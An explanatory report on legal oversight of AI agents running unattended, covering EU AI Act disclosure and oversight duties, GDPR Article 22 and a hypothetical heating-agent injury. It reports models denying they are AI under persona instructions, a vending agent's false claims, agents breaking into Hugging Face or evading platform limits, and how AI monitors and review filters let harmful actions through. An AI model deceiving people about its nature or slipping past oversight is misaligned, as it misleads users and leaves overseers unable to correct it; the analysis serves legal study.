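# Legal oversight of AI systems operating with little or no human participation

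## What it means for an AI system to run unattended

An AI system runs unattended when no person approves or watches its individual actions, though people may still set its goals beforehand or review the results afterwards. Legal oversight of AI covers the rules and institutions by which governments and courts control how organisations build and use AI systems, and decide who is responsible when those systems cause harm. Legislators wrote many of those rules on the assumption that a person reads what a system produces and then decides what to do about it. AI agents challenge that assumption because they pursue a goal by planning and taking actions themselves, through tools such as email, databases, payments or code, and can take thousands of these actions while everyone responsible for them is asleep.

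*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that existing regulatory frameworks treat AI systems as static artifacts whose effects pass through human users, and that agents break this assumption by definition. This slightly overstates the point, because an agent that asks a person before every action still acts through that person. The assumption fails when no person is involved, and organisations choose how much human involvement to keep.

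### What makes a system an agent

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024, does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that distinguish agents in practice. An agent breaks a broad goal into ordered sub-tasks. It uses outside tools, which the paper considers the critical difference from a bare language model. It carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval of each one. It changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email, moving money or rewriting a database. It checks the results and adjusts its plan. A system with these features fits the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the same position, but describes the Commission's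 thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

Gardhouse and colleagues recount a small trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found products that employees wanted and adjusted its stock, but it also kept selling metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses built up over a run of small decisions, so nobody could point to one faulty output as the cause.

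### The overnight heating case

In a hypothetical case with more at stake, a housing company uses an agent to manage heating and repairs for 2,000 flats. A manager set the agent's goals in advance. Over one night, the agent takes 4,000 actions that no person sees. Most are trivial, such as reading a sensor, booking a plumber or adjusting a thermostat. But it also accepts an offer from a supplier's agent, connects the supplier's control tool to the heating system, and lowers the heat in one block. A pipe there bursts and injures a tenant.

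Over an eight-hour night, 4,000 actions come to about one every seven seconds. Nobody could carefully consider and approve each one at that pace. Someone skimming the list the next morning might also miss the three entries that matter to the tenant (the offer, the connection and the change of temperature).

### Goals, approvals and the power to step in

A lawyer has to separate three questions that the word "autonomous" combines: who sets the goal, who approves each action, and who can step in while the agent is running. Most people would call the heating agent autonomous. At the housing company, a manager set the goal and nobody approved the actions. Whether anyone could have stepped in depends on facts such as whether the system had an off-switch, who could reach it, and whether an alarm would have woken them. The word "supervised" is just as broad. A company would probably use it if an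 engineer watched a live feed all night but approved nothing, or if a manager confirmed every new contract by phone but saw nothing else.

These arrangements have common labels. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person to approve an action. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can interrupt. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves actions or watches while the system runs, which is how the housing company's agent ran overnight. More than one label can apply to the same agent, since a company may require approval for contracts but not for thermostats.

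People also move between the arrangements as they get used to a product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, which is plausible, although experienced users may simply be attempting harder tasks. The data come from interactive sessions, in which somebody is usually at the keyboard, so they provide little evidence about what happens when nobody is watching.

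*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out and depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day, so it has high autonomy and low agency. A far more powerful agent has low autonomy if it is designed to check with its user before every step. Autonomy on this account is a design decision, which has a legal consequence the paper does not spell out. If the housing company could have run the same software with more human involvement, a court or regulator can ask why it didn't.

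### Degrees of autonomy

Graded scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. It also cites the levels of driving automation in the industry standard SAE J3016 as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation. Feng and colleagues base their own scale on the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the heating agent.

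| Level | User's role | What the user does | The housing company's night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The manager decides each heating change and the agent suggests settings |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks, and can take over at any time | The manager handles contracts while the agent handles repairs |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; the agent leads | The agent asks which blocks matter most, then carries on |
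| 4 | Approver | Answers only when the agent is stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off | The agent wakes the manager before it signs with a new supplier |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The manager can read the log or shut the whole agent down |

Level 5 is the clearest case of unattended operation. A level 4 agent also runs unattended whenever nothing prompts it to ask for approval, and what prompts it depends partly on instructions somebody wrote earlier. If the housing company had required approval for every new supplier, its agent would have stopped and waited. With a rule that covered only payments above a certain sum, the agent might have gone ahead. Feng and colleagues list two unsolved problems. An agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, and people who disengage may end up approving whatever the agent submits.

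Sources use "full" autonomy in different senses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. One scale it reproduces reserves the top level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. Nannini and colleagues use the term in a weaker sense, for the fifth level of automation in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard. They treat a system that changes its own goals or field of use, free of outside control, as science fiction. The heating agent is far more limited than that. It has one job, which a manager gave it and could have taken away the day before, yet it ran for a whole night with nobody there. The legal difficulties begin with this kind of unattended operation, whether or not any system is fully autonomous in the stronger sense.

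### How much agents do without people

Most of the turns that Anthropic observed in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds from when the agent started work to when it stopped. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Across the company's wider customer traffic, 73% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. However, customers may also have people checking the work later, where Anthropic cannot see them. The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a reversible action can have irreversible results. If an agent lowers the heat in a block of flats, anyone can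 turn it up again, but a pipe may already have burst.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a much longer figure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. The hours refer to how long a task would take a human, not how long the model runs, and the tests involve no human interaction or real-world consequences. The figure describes what the model can do and is not evidence of how long companies leave agents unattended.

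The largest numbers come from the companies that build the models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's account from September 2026, which says that around 30,000 agents are at work at any given time on its most-used internal research platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it goes through, and in an analysis of more than a billion agent decisions from August, it blocked about one in 47,000. The monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 go to a person. Software therefore does nearly all of this checking, although Anthropic also says Claude works fully autonomously in no measured area of its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published some weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by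 mid-August. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and neither is much like an ordinary business that uses AI, such as a landlord.

Evidence from ordinary businesses comes mostly from surveys. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) found that 41% of the organisations surveyed let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Some 65% said they could halt an agent immediately, and 52% monitored most or all of their agents live. In a November 2026 survey by PYMNTS, only 20% of large US companies were willing to let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) found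 that, among organisations already deploying autonomous agents, the share that let them make some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The surveys asked different people different questions, and the answers record what executives believe or intend, so none of them gives a reliable rate of unattended operation. Still, a fair number of companies say their agents already sign contracts, so the heating case is hard to dismiss as far-fetched.

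### The parties, and the law before and after harm

The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the heating case, the provider is the software firm behind the agent. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, in this case the housing company. The user is the manager who gave the agent its goals. The tenant is an affected person, meaning anyone whose rights or interests the system's actions affect, whether or not they use it.

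Real arrangements involve more parties than this. Nannini and colleagues point out that the company behind the underlying general-purpose model is often not the company that built the agent, and that the AI Act gives the two different obligations. The supplier's agent has its own deployer, provider and perhaps model company, so one burst pipe may involve six organisations. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each party knows about the others' part of the system. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services, human or AI, so an agent that requests a service from another agent becomes that agent's user.

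Some law applies to these parties before anything goes wrong. These *ex ante* rules require testing, documentation or safeguards, and a company can break them even if no pipe bursts. The AI Act works largely in this way. Most of its duties, including human oversight, apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk, and those duties take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Liability applies after harm, or *ex post*. The injured tenant may have a claim, and a court has to decide whose act caused the injury, whether anyone was at fault, and who pays. In practice, the two bodies of law depend on each other. A court can reconstruct the night only if someone kept records, and where no *ex ante* rule covers an agent, the prospect of paying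 damages may be the main legal reason to take care.

In both bodies of law, people fill four roles. They read notices and act on what they learn, oversee a system and stop it when it goes wrong, make the decisions that carry legal effect, and commit the wrongs that their intention or carelessness makes unlawful. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, observe that rules on authority, negligence, consent, record-keeping and liability all assume human conduct, and that an organisation can normally explain an event by pointing to the person who approved it. On the night of the burst pipe, nobody filled any of these roles in the usual way. The supplier's offer went to software, no one was watching, the agent made the choice, and no one intended or even knew of the change that preceded the injury. But someone at the housing company had decided to let the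 agent run this way, and Artzt and deVadoss would attach the legal duties to that decision.

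## Disclosure rules when no person reads the disclosure

A disclosure rule is a legal duty to give information to users, business customers, regulators or the public. Such rules appeal to legislators because they leave the choice with the recipient and do not require the state to approve each product. In the heating case, however, the supplier's offer went to software, and the tenant knew nothing until the pipe burst. Whether disclosure could have helped her depends on who had to tell what to whom. AI law contains four distinct disclosure duties.

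### Four kinds of disclosure

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, protects people who interact with an AI system or see its output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain its requirements. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Companies that breach these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

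The European Commission's Guidelines are not binding, but they are more specific about agents than the Act. An agent that books, negotiates or buys things must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, including when it relies on another AI system's output. A text on a matter of public interest is exempt from labelling if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Automated review does not count, so an agent that publishes unattended cannot use this exemption.

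Other disclosure duties apply between companies in the supply chain. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use, covering matters such as its purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. Article 53 requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them for regulators and to give the firms that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the model documents go to authorities and downstream providers, whereas Article 50 concerns the people who encounter a system or its outputs. In the heating case, the model company would inform the software firm. The software firm would have to inform the housing company only if the agent were high-risk or their contract required it, and none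 of the three would have to tell the tenant anything.

California and New York have laws requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to inform regulators and the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties under the Act. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes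 effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law applies to a landlord or to a small software firm that only builds a heating agent on someone else's model.

The AI Act gives separate rights to people subject to a decision. Deployers must tell them when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 then lets a person ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, a category that includes the supply of heating. The injured tenant would therefore probably have no right to an explanation,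 whether or not her landlord's agent counts as high-risk.

### The argument for disclosure

All four duties rest on roughly the same argument, which has four premises:

1. A person receives the information.
2. It arrives in time to affect what happens.
3. The person who receives it can act on it.
4. It stays true for as long as people rely on it.

If all these premises hold, people can use the information to protect themselves or others, and the state does not have to make their choices for them. If any premise fails, the notice may protect nobody, even if the company fully complies with the rule.

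Doubts about this argument are much older than AI agents. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that such duties rarely achieve their aims, because people face too many disclosures, each too long, about decisions they often do not want to study. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it. At that rate, between two and four people would read a letter sent to 2,000 flats. The real number would probably be higher, since a tenant has more reason to read about her own heating than a shopper has to read a software licence, but most tenants seem unlikely to study a long document.

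The European Commission's Guidelines describe terms of use as "often not read by users" and treat a disclosure that appears only there as insufficient. They call for short, prominent notices during the interaction, such as a spoken sentence at the start of a call or a label at the top of an email. They also advise providers to keep notices proportionate, because people stop noticing banners they see constantly. This is a sensible response to the evidence on licence agreements, but it works only if a person is on the call or reading the email.

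### When software receives the terms

Suppose the supplier's terms stated that its control tool could override the housing company's minimum temperature. A manager who read that clause would probably have refused it, or at least asked a question. The supplier had made full disclosure on paper, but the heating agent accepted the offer and no person at the housing company saw the clause.

Article 50 would not have required the supplier's agent to announce itself to the heating agent. The duty protects natural persons, and the European Commission's Guidelines exclude background exchanges between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach anyone. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, the duty to mark synthetic content also does not cover outputs that pass only between machines without any human exposure. That leaves the heating agent's duty to identify itself to the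 manager at key steps. If signing with a new supplier is such a step, the manager should have received a notice, but a notice that arrives at three in the morning may well go unread until the manager wakes up.

Software may nevertheless be a better reader than the person it replaces. An agent can read every document in full and compare it with instructions its deployer wrote earlier. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect that agents could compare boilerplate terms for users who lack the time to do so. If suppliers published their terms in a standard machine-readable form, the heating agent could have checked the temperature clause in a fraction of a second, before it accepted anything. That would restore the timing premise. It would also restore the ability to act, provided the housing company had told its agent which clauses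 to refuse. The premise that a person receives the information would still be false, but an agent acting for that person would receive it.

This reply is convincing about agents reading the terms but less convincing about what they do afterwards. Websites have long used a simple form of machine-readable terms called robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site automated visitors may open. Pattison and colleagues report that most traditional scrapers respected it and still do, while early AI agents such as PerplexityBot disregarded it. An agent can also read a clause and misjudge it. One as easy to persuade as the agent that ran the office vending machine might be swayed by a cleverly worded contract. The licence study shows how seldom people open the terms, but it offers no evidence that an agent would weigh them as the people it acts for would want. Making terms machine-readable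 also does not ensure that they are accurate, or settle whether terms that an agent accepts bind the company that deployed it.

### People who never meet the system

The tenant is in a worse position than the manager because she has no dealings with the agent. Article 50's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI applies only to direct interaction, which the European Commission understands as a two-way exchange between a person and the system. A change in the temperature of her radiators is unlikely to qualify. If the agent had texted her and could answer her reply, she would have been entitled to know that AI had written the message, but not that the agent was about to turn down the heat.

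Even if the tenant had known, she could have done little with the information, because she could not switch landlords overnight the way a shopper who dislikes a licence can close the page. Better drafting of the disclosure would not change that. Her one power under the AI Act is the right of any affected person to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces these rules. A complaint could lead to a fine, but only if the company broke a rule.

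Among the people who encounter agents, website operators are easier to inform, because agents can identify themselves to the websites they visit. Pattison and colleagues make this part of an exchange in which the agent declares its identity, its purpose and the person who authorised it, and the website discloses how it treats agents. The first three premises then hold for website operators, because the information reaches them before the agent does anything important and they can refuse access, limit it or set conditions, often automatically. This does not help a tenant asleep in a cold flat, who has no website and no way to turn the agent away.

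Developers also have a reason not to make their agents identify themselves. Platforms including Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times have introduced terms that restrict automated access, and they may block agents that identify themselves. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which developers build agents to evade these restrictions and platforms devise new ones. They propose a strong presumption that users may send an authorised agent wherever they could go themselves, with restrictions only where a platform can point to concrete harm. They argue openly from the consumer's side, and platforms would no doubt object. But their proposal addresses the incentive to hide agents, which a duty to identify them does not address on its own.

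Even an agent willing to talk may give false information about itself. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models disclose that they are AI when asked. They gave each of six text models 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of background instructions, repeating each combination ten times, for 7,000 cases per model. Another model graded the answers, and evasive replies counted as failures. With ordinary instructions to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed almost every time. When the instructions gave the model a simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models. When the instructions told the model never to say that it was AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of cases. The researchers then added an instruction to disclose whenever asked, but the rate stayed below 25%.

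The models date from 2025 or earlier, and each test was a single question and answer in English, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents. The weakness still matters for Article 50, which makes the provider responsible for disclosure throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A provider can build an agent that identifies itself, but a deployer may be able to undo this with one sentence of instructions. Gausen and colleagues also concede that disclosure on request cannot help people who never think to ask. Agents can also make false statements without a bad instruction. The vending-machine agent recounted by Gardhouse and colleagues proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Technical identifiers that do not depend on what an agent writes about itself could avoid some of these problems.

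### When the action is over in seconds

Article 50 requires disclosure no later than the first interaction. That deadline suits a conversation, in which a person learns that the caller is an AI system and then decides whether to continue. It suits a chain of 4,000 actions much less well. One notice at the start of the evening would tell the manager only that the agent was running, which he already knew. If he received a notice for every action, he would soon ignore them all. The housing company could instead choose a few events that justify waking someone, such as a contract with a new supplier or a large drop in temperature. Such a message is useful only if the agent waits for an answer or someone can reverse the action in time, so the company would be relying on human oversight as much as on disclosure.

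The other duties apply even later. An explanation under Article 86 comes only after a decision has affected someone. California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines may be fast for a government office, but a pipe can burst within an hour. These deadlines make sense for preventing the next incident, but they do not support the claim that disclosure protects the people affected by the current one.

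Information about an agent can be timely if it describes the arrangement rather than each individual action. Weeks before the first cold night, the housing company could have written to its tenants that software would control their heating overnight, what the lowest permitted temperature was, and which number to call if a flat went cold. The letter would have given the tenant a way to act, provided somebody answered the phone. Article 50 does not appear to require such a letter. Its main purpose is to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI, but the tenant's problem was that she did not know who could turn the heating back up.

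### When the system changes after the document is written

A written disclosure describes a system at one moment, which suits the static artifacts that Gardhouse and colleagues think regulators had in mind. The heating agent changed overnight without anyone editing its code. Even if the provider's documents correctly listed every connected tool at the start of the night, the list was wrong once the agent connected the supplier's control tool, and any risk assessment that relied on the list was out of date. Article 13 does anticipate some change, because it requires the instructions for use to describe changes that the provider planned at the time of the original assessment. Those changes are unlikely to include a tool that the agent connected after a stranger offered it.

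Nannini and colleagues would have providers begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. They also argue that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Drift here means a change in how a deployed system behaves that nobody assessed before its use. Their conclusion seems right for the information duties, because a provider cannot accurately describe behaviour it cannot follow. But some drift is traceable, and the conclusion does not cover it. If the provider can detect that its agent has connected a new tool, it can correct the documents, and a machine-readable inventory could change within seconds. Such live documentation would partly restore the premise that information stays true, but it would also have to reach a person or software able to respond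 to the change.

Accurate documents about each part of a system may still not describe the whole. The model company could describe its model correctly, the software firm its agent, and the supplier its control tool, yet none of them would have described what happened when the agent connected the tool to an old building's heating system. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that obligations based on provider disclosure do not adequately deal with responsibility spread across so many parties. More documents would not solve this unless some party also had a duty to examine the combination.

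In practice, the documents are often missing. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, compiled by Leon Staufer and colleagues, recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents. Developers had published no internal safety testing results for 25 of them, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Developers may have run tests that they did not publish, so the figures measure disclosure, not safety. They also predate the application of Article 50, which would have made little difference because it does not require anyone to publish safety results. A housing company comparing agents before buying one would have found little published information about their safety.

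### Disclosure to expert readers

Much of the case against disclosure concerns consumers, but regulators read documents as part of their job, know what a missing test means, and can demand more information or impose penalties. Disclosure to them restores the premises that a person receives the information and can act on it. It restores the timing premise only for harm that develops slowly or might happen again. Whether the information stays true depends on how often the developer has to update it and whether anyone checks. California prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason to be careful, but a regulator who sees only the developer's account will struggle to spot false statements without an independent audit.

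Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure should vary with its audience. People subject to a decision, the wider public and a company's competitors use information for different purposes, so neither full disclosure nor full secrecy works well. Cofone and Strandburg accept that companies' common objections, that openness would reveal trade secrets or let people game the system, are sometimes justified, but warn that these objections can also hide bias or poor work. They propose first releasing relatively safe information, in particular how often a system makes errors, of what kind, and for which groups. If the errors fall unevenly, the law would presume that further disclosure is due unless the company shows otherwise.

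For the heating agent, a regulator might ask how often its temperature cuts left flats below the agreed minimum, and whether the cold flats were concentrated in particular blocks. These figures would reveal little about the software, and no tenant would have to read them. Requiring them might also help before the regulator received them, because a company must measure its error rate in order to report it. If the housing company had counted its cold flats, it might have noticed a problem weeks before the pipe burst. This benefit does not depend on a reader in the ordinary sense, but someone probably has to be able to punish companies for inventing the numbers. None of the four existing kinds of disclosure duty would have required the housing company to send such figures to a regulator.

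## Human oversight as a legal requirement

Disclosure rules leave it to the recipient to act on the information. A human oversight rule goes further and requires that people be able to understand, monitor, override or stop a system in use. This looks like the better protection for the tenant, because she could not turn up the heating in her block but someone at the housing company perhaps could have. In EU law, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are relevant to whether anyone had to be able to intervene.

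### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret the output, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

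Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. The Act requires approval only when a remote biometric identification system finds a match. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Legislators could have required approval for other high-risk systems too, but did not. An agent could probably run unattended for long periods and still comply with Article 14 if someone could oversee it effectively.

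It is still unclear how much "effectively" requires. Nannini and colleagues report that a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, logging and transparency, but it had not reached public consultation by early 2026.

The July 2026 amendment changed the dates on which these duties apply but did not change the wording of Article 14. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the December 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and the August 2028 date to systems embedded in products that already have their own safety legislation. In the recitals to the amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators attributed the new dates to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. They also relaxed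 a related duty, so that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

The same amendment may take the heating agent out of Article 14 altogether. AI used in the supply of heating is high-risk if it is a safety component, and the recitals now tie a safety function to the provider's intended purpose. Systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify as safety components. A software firm that sells its agent to save fuel and book plumbers could argue that it never had to build in human oversight, even though the agent's failure injured someone.

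### What the deployer must do

If the agent is high-risk and the software firm has supplied a live display, alarms and a stop button, the housing company's duties come from Article 26. In the consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Paragraph 5 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

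Gardhouse and colleagues find a mismatch between the two articles. Providers must either build in oversight measures or tell deployers which ones to implement. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but according to the paper, this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. The monitoring duty requires deployers only to observe the system passively and suspend its use once a risk appears. Their only explicit oversight duty is therefore to assign competent people to oversee the system. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that providers must design for oversight but deployers need not put it into practice, although deployers are closest to what the system does.

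The text allows a stricter reading. Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the oversight measures the provider indicated, which seems to assume that it will implement them. The instructions for use must also cover oversight measures, so a deployer that ignores those measures is arguably not following the instructions. Article 27 requires some deployers to describe how they implement oversight in an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. But that duty falls mainly on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit and insurance scoring, and critical infrastructure is exempt. A court could still reject the paper's conclusion, though a landlord's lawyer would rely on the ambiguity.

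Even under the stricter reading, the tenant gets only as much oversight as the provider's instructions require. A provider that advertises an agent's ability to work through the night has little reason to require staff to monitor it at night. The deployer's duty to suspend the system begins only when it has reason to suspect a risk, and at three in the morning nobody at the housing company suspected anything. Unless a court treats an unread alarm as a reason to suspect a risk, a company that checks its system less often will have to suspend it less often.

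### Decisions that data protection law reserves for people

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

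Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so much depends on how courts read that word. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied a number. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duties to them under Article 22. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the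 person never invokes it.

The judgment suggests that a company cannot satisfy Article 22 by having a person at the end of the process who merely follows the machine's recommendation. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities likewise say that the review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If the housing company's agent scored applicants for flats and a manager signed whatever it recommended, Article 22 would very likely apply, and it might also apply to the firm that produced the scores.

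The injured tenant would have more difficulty because Article 22 concerns the processing of personal data, and an agent can lower the heat in a whole block without using data about anyone in particular. Her case would be stronger if the agent had chosen her block because of its residents' payment records, or had set each flat's temperature from a profile of the household.

Article 22 may yet change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member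 states had agreed their position on the package. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so the original Article 22 remains law for now.

### What an overseer needs

A person with a stop button can protect others only if that person has information about what the system is doing, time to consider it, the competence to judge it and the authority to intervene. The system must also have a safe state to return to. EU law mentions most of these conditions in some form, but AI agents make each of them harder to meet.

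The agent's log could record all 4,000 actions, but one of the three entries that mattered to the tenant, the connection of the supplier's tool, might have looked like routine maintenance. Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that people can follow the relevant behaviour in real time. They add that the software firm would need to know a lot about the underlying model to help overseers interpret the agent, and that the AI Act does not require the model company to disclose enough for this. However, an overseer of the heating agent may not need to understand the model. A caretaker could have learned what he needed to know from an alarm reporting that the temperature in a block had fallen below 15 degrees.

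The lack of time is easier to quantify. If a reviewer needs 90 seconds to consider an action properly, 4,000 actions take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. The housing company would need 13 people to review them all in an eight-hour night. While one reviewer considered an action, the agent would take about 12 more, unless it had to wait for an answer. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be costly enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, as 13 night reviewers for one landlord would be.

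The obvious remedy is a filter that selects actions for review. If it flags 1% of the night's actions, the reviewer has 40 to consider, which takes one hour. Now suppose that five of the 4,000 actions are harmful and the filter catches 80% of them. The reviewer sees four, and the fifth goes through every night. The reviewer also has to recognise those four among 36 harmless ones. In general, if a night contains *H* harmful actions, the filter flags a share *f* of them, and the reviewer stops a share *r* of those flagged, the number that get through is

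*H* × (1 − *f* × *r*)

One harmful action gets through each night if the reviewer is perfect, and three get through if the reviewer stops half of the harmful actions in the queue. The figures are invented, but they show why a company cannot judge its oversight by the filter alone.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, made a similar point to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He warned that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. Because it concerns detailed supervision, it does not rule out having a person deal with a few selected actions.

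Article 26(2) addresses competence more directly than the other conditions, but an agent with many tools needs an overseer with several kinds of competence. The heating agent signed a contract, changed a software connection and altered the temperature of an old building. A heating engineer might have spotted the danger to the pipes but missed the clause in the contract, and a purchasing manager would probably have done the reverse. The housing company could divide the oversight between them if both were on call.

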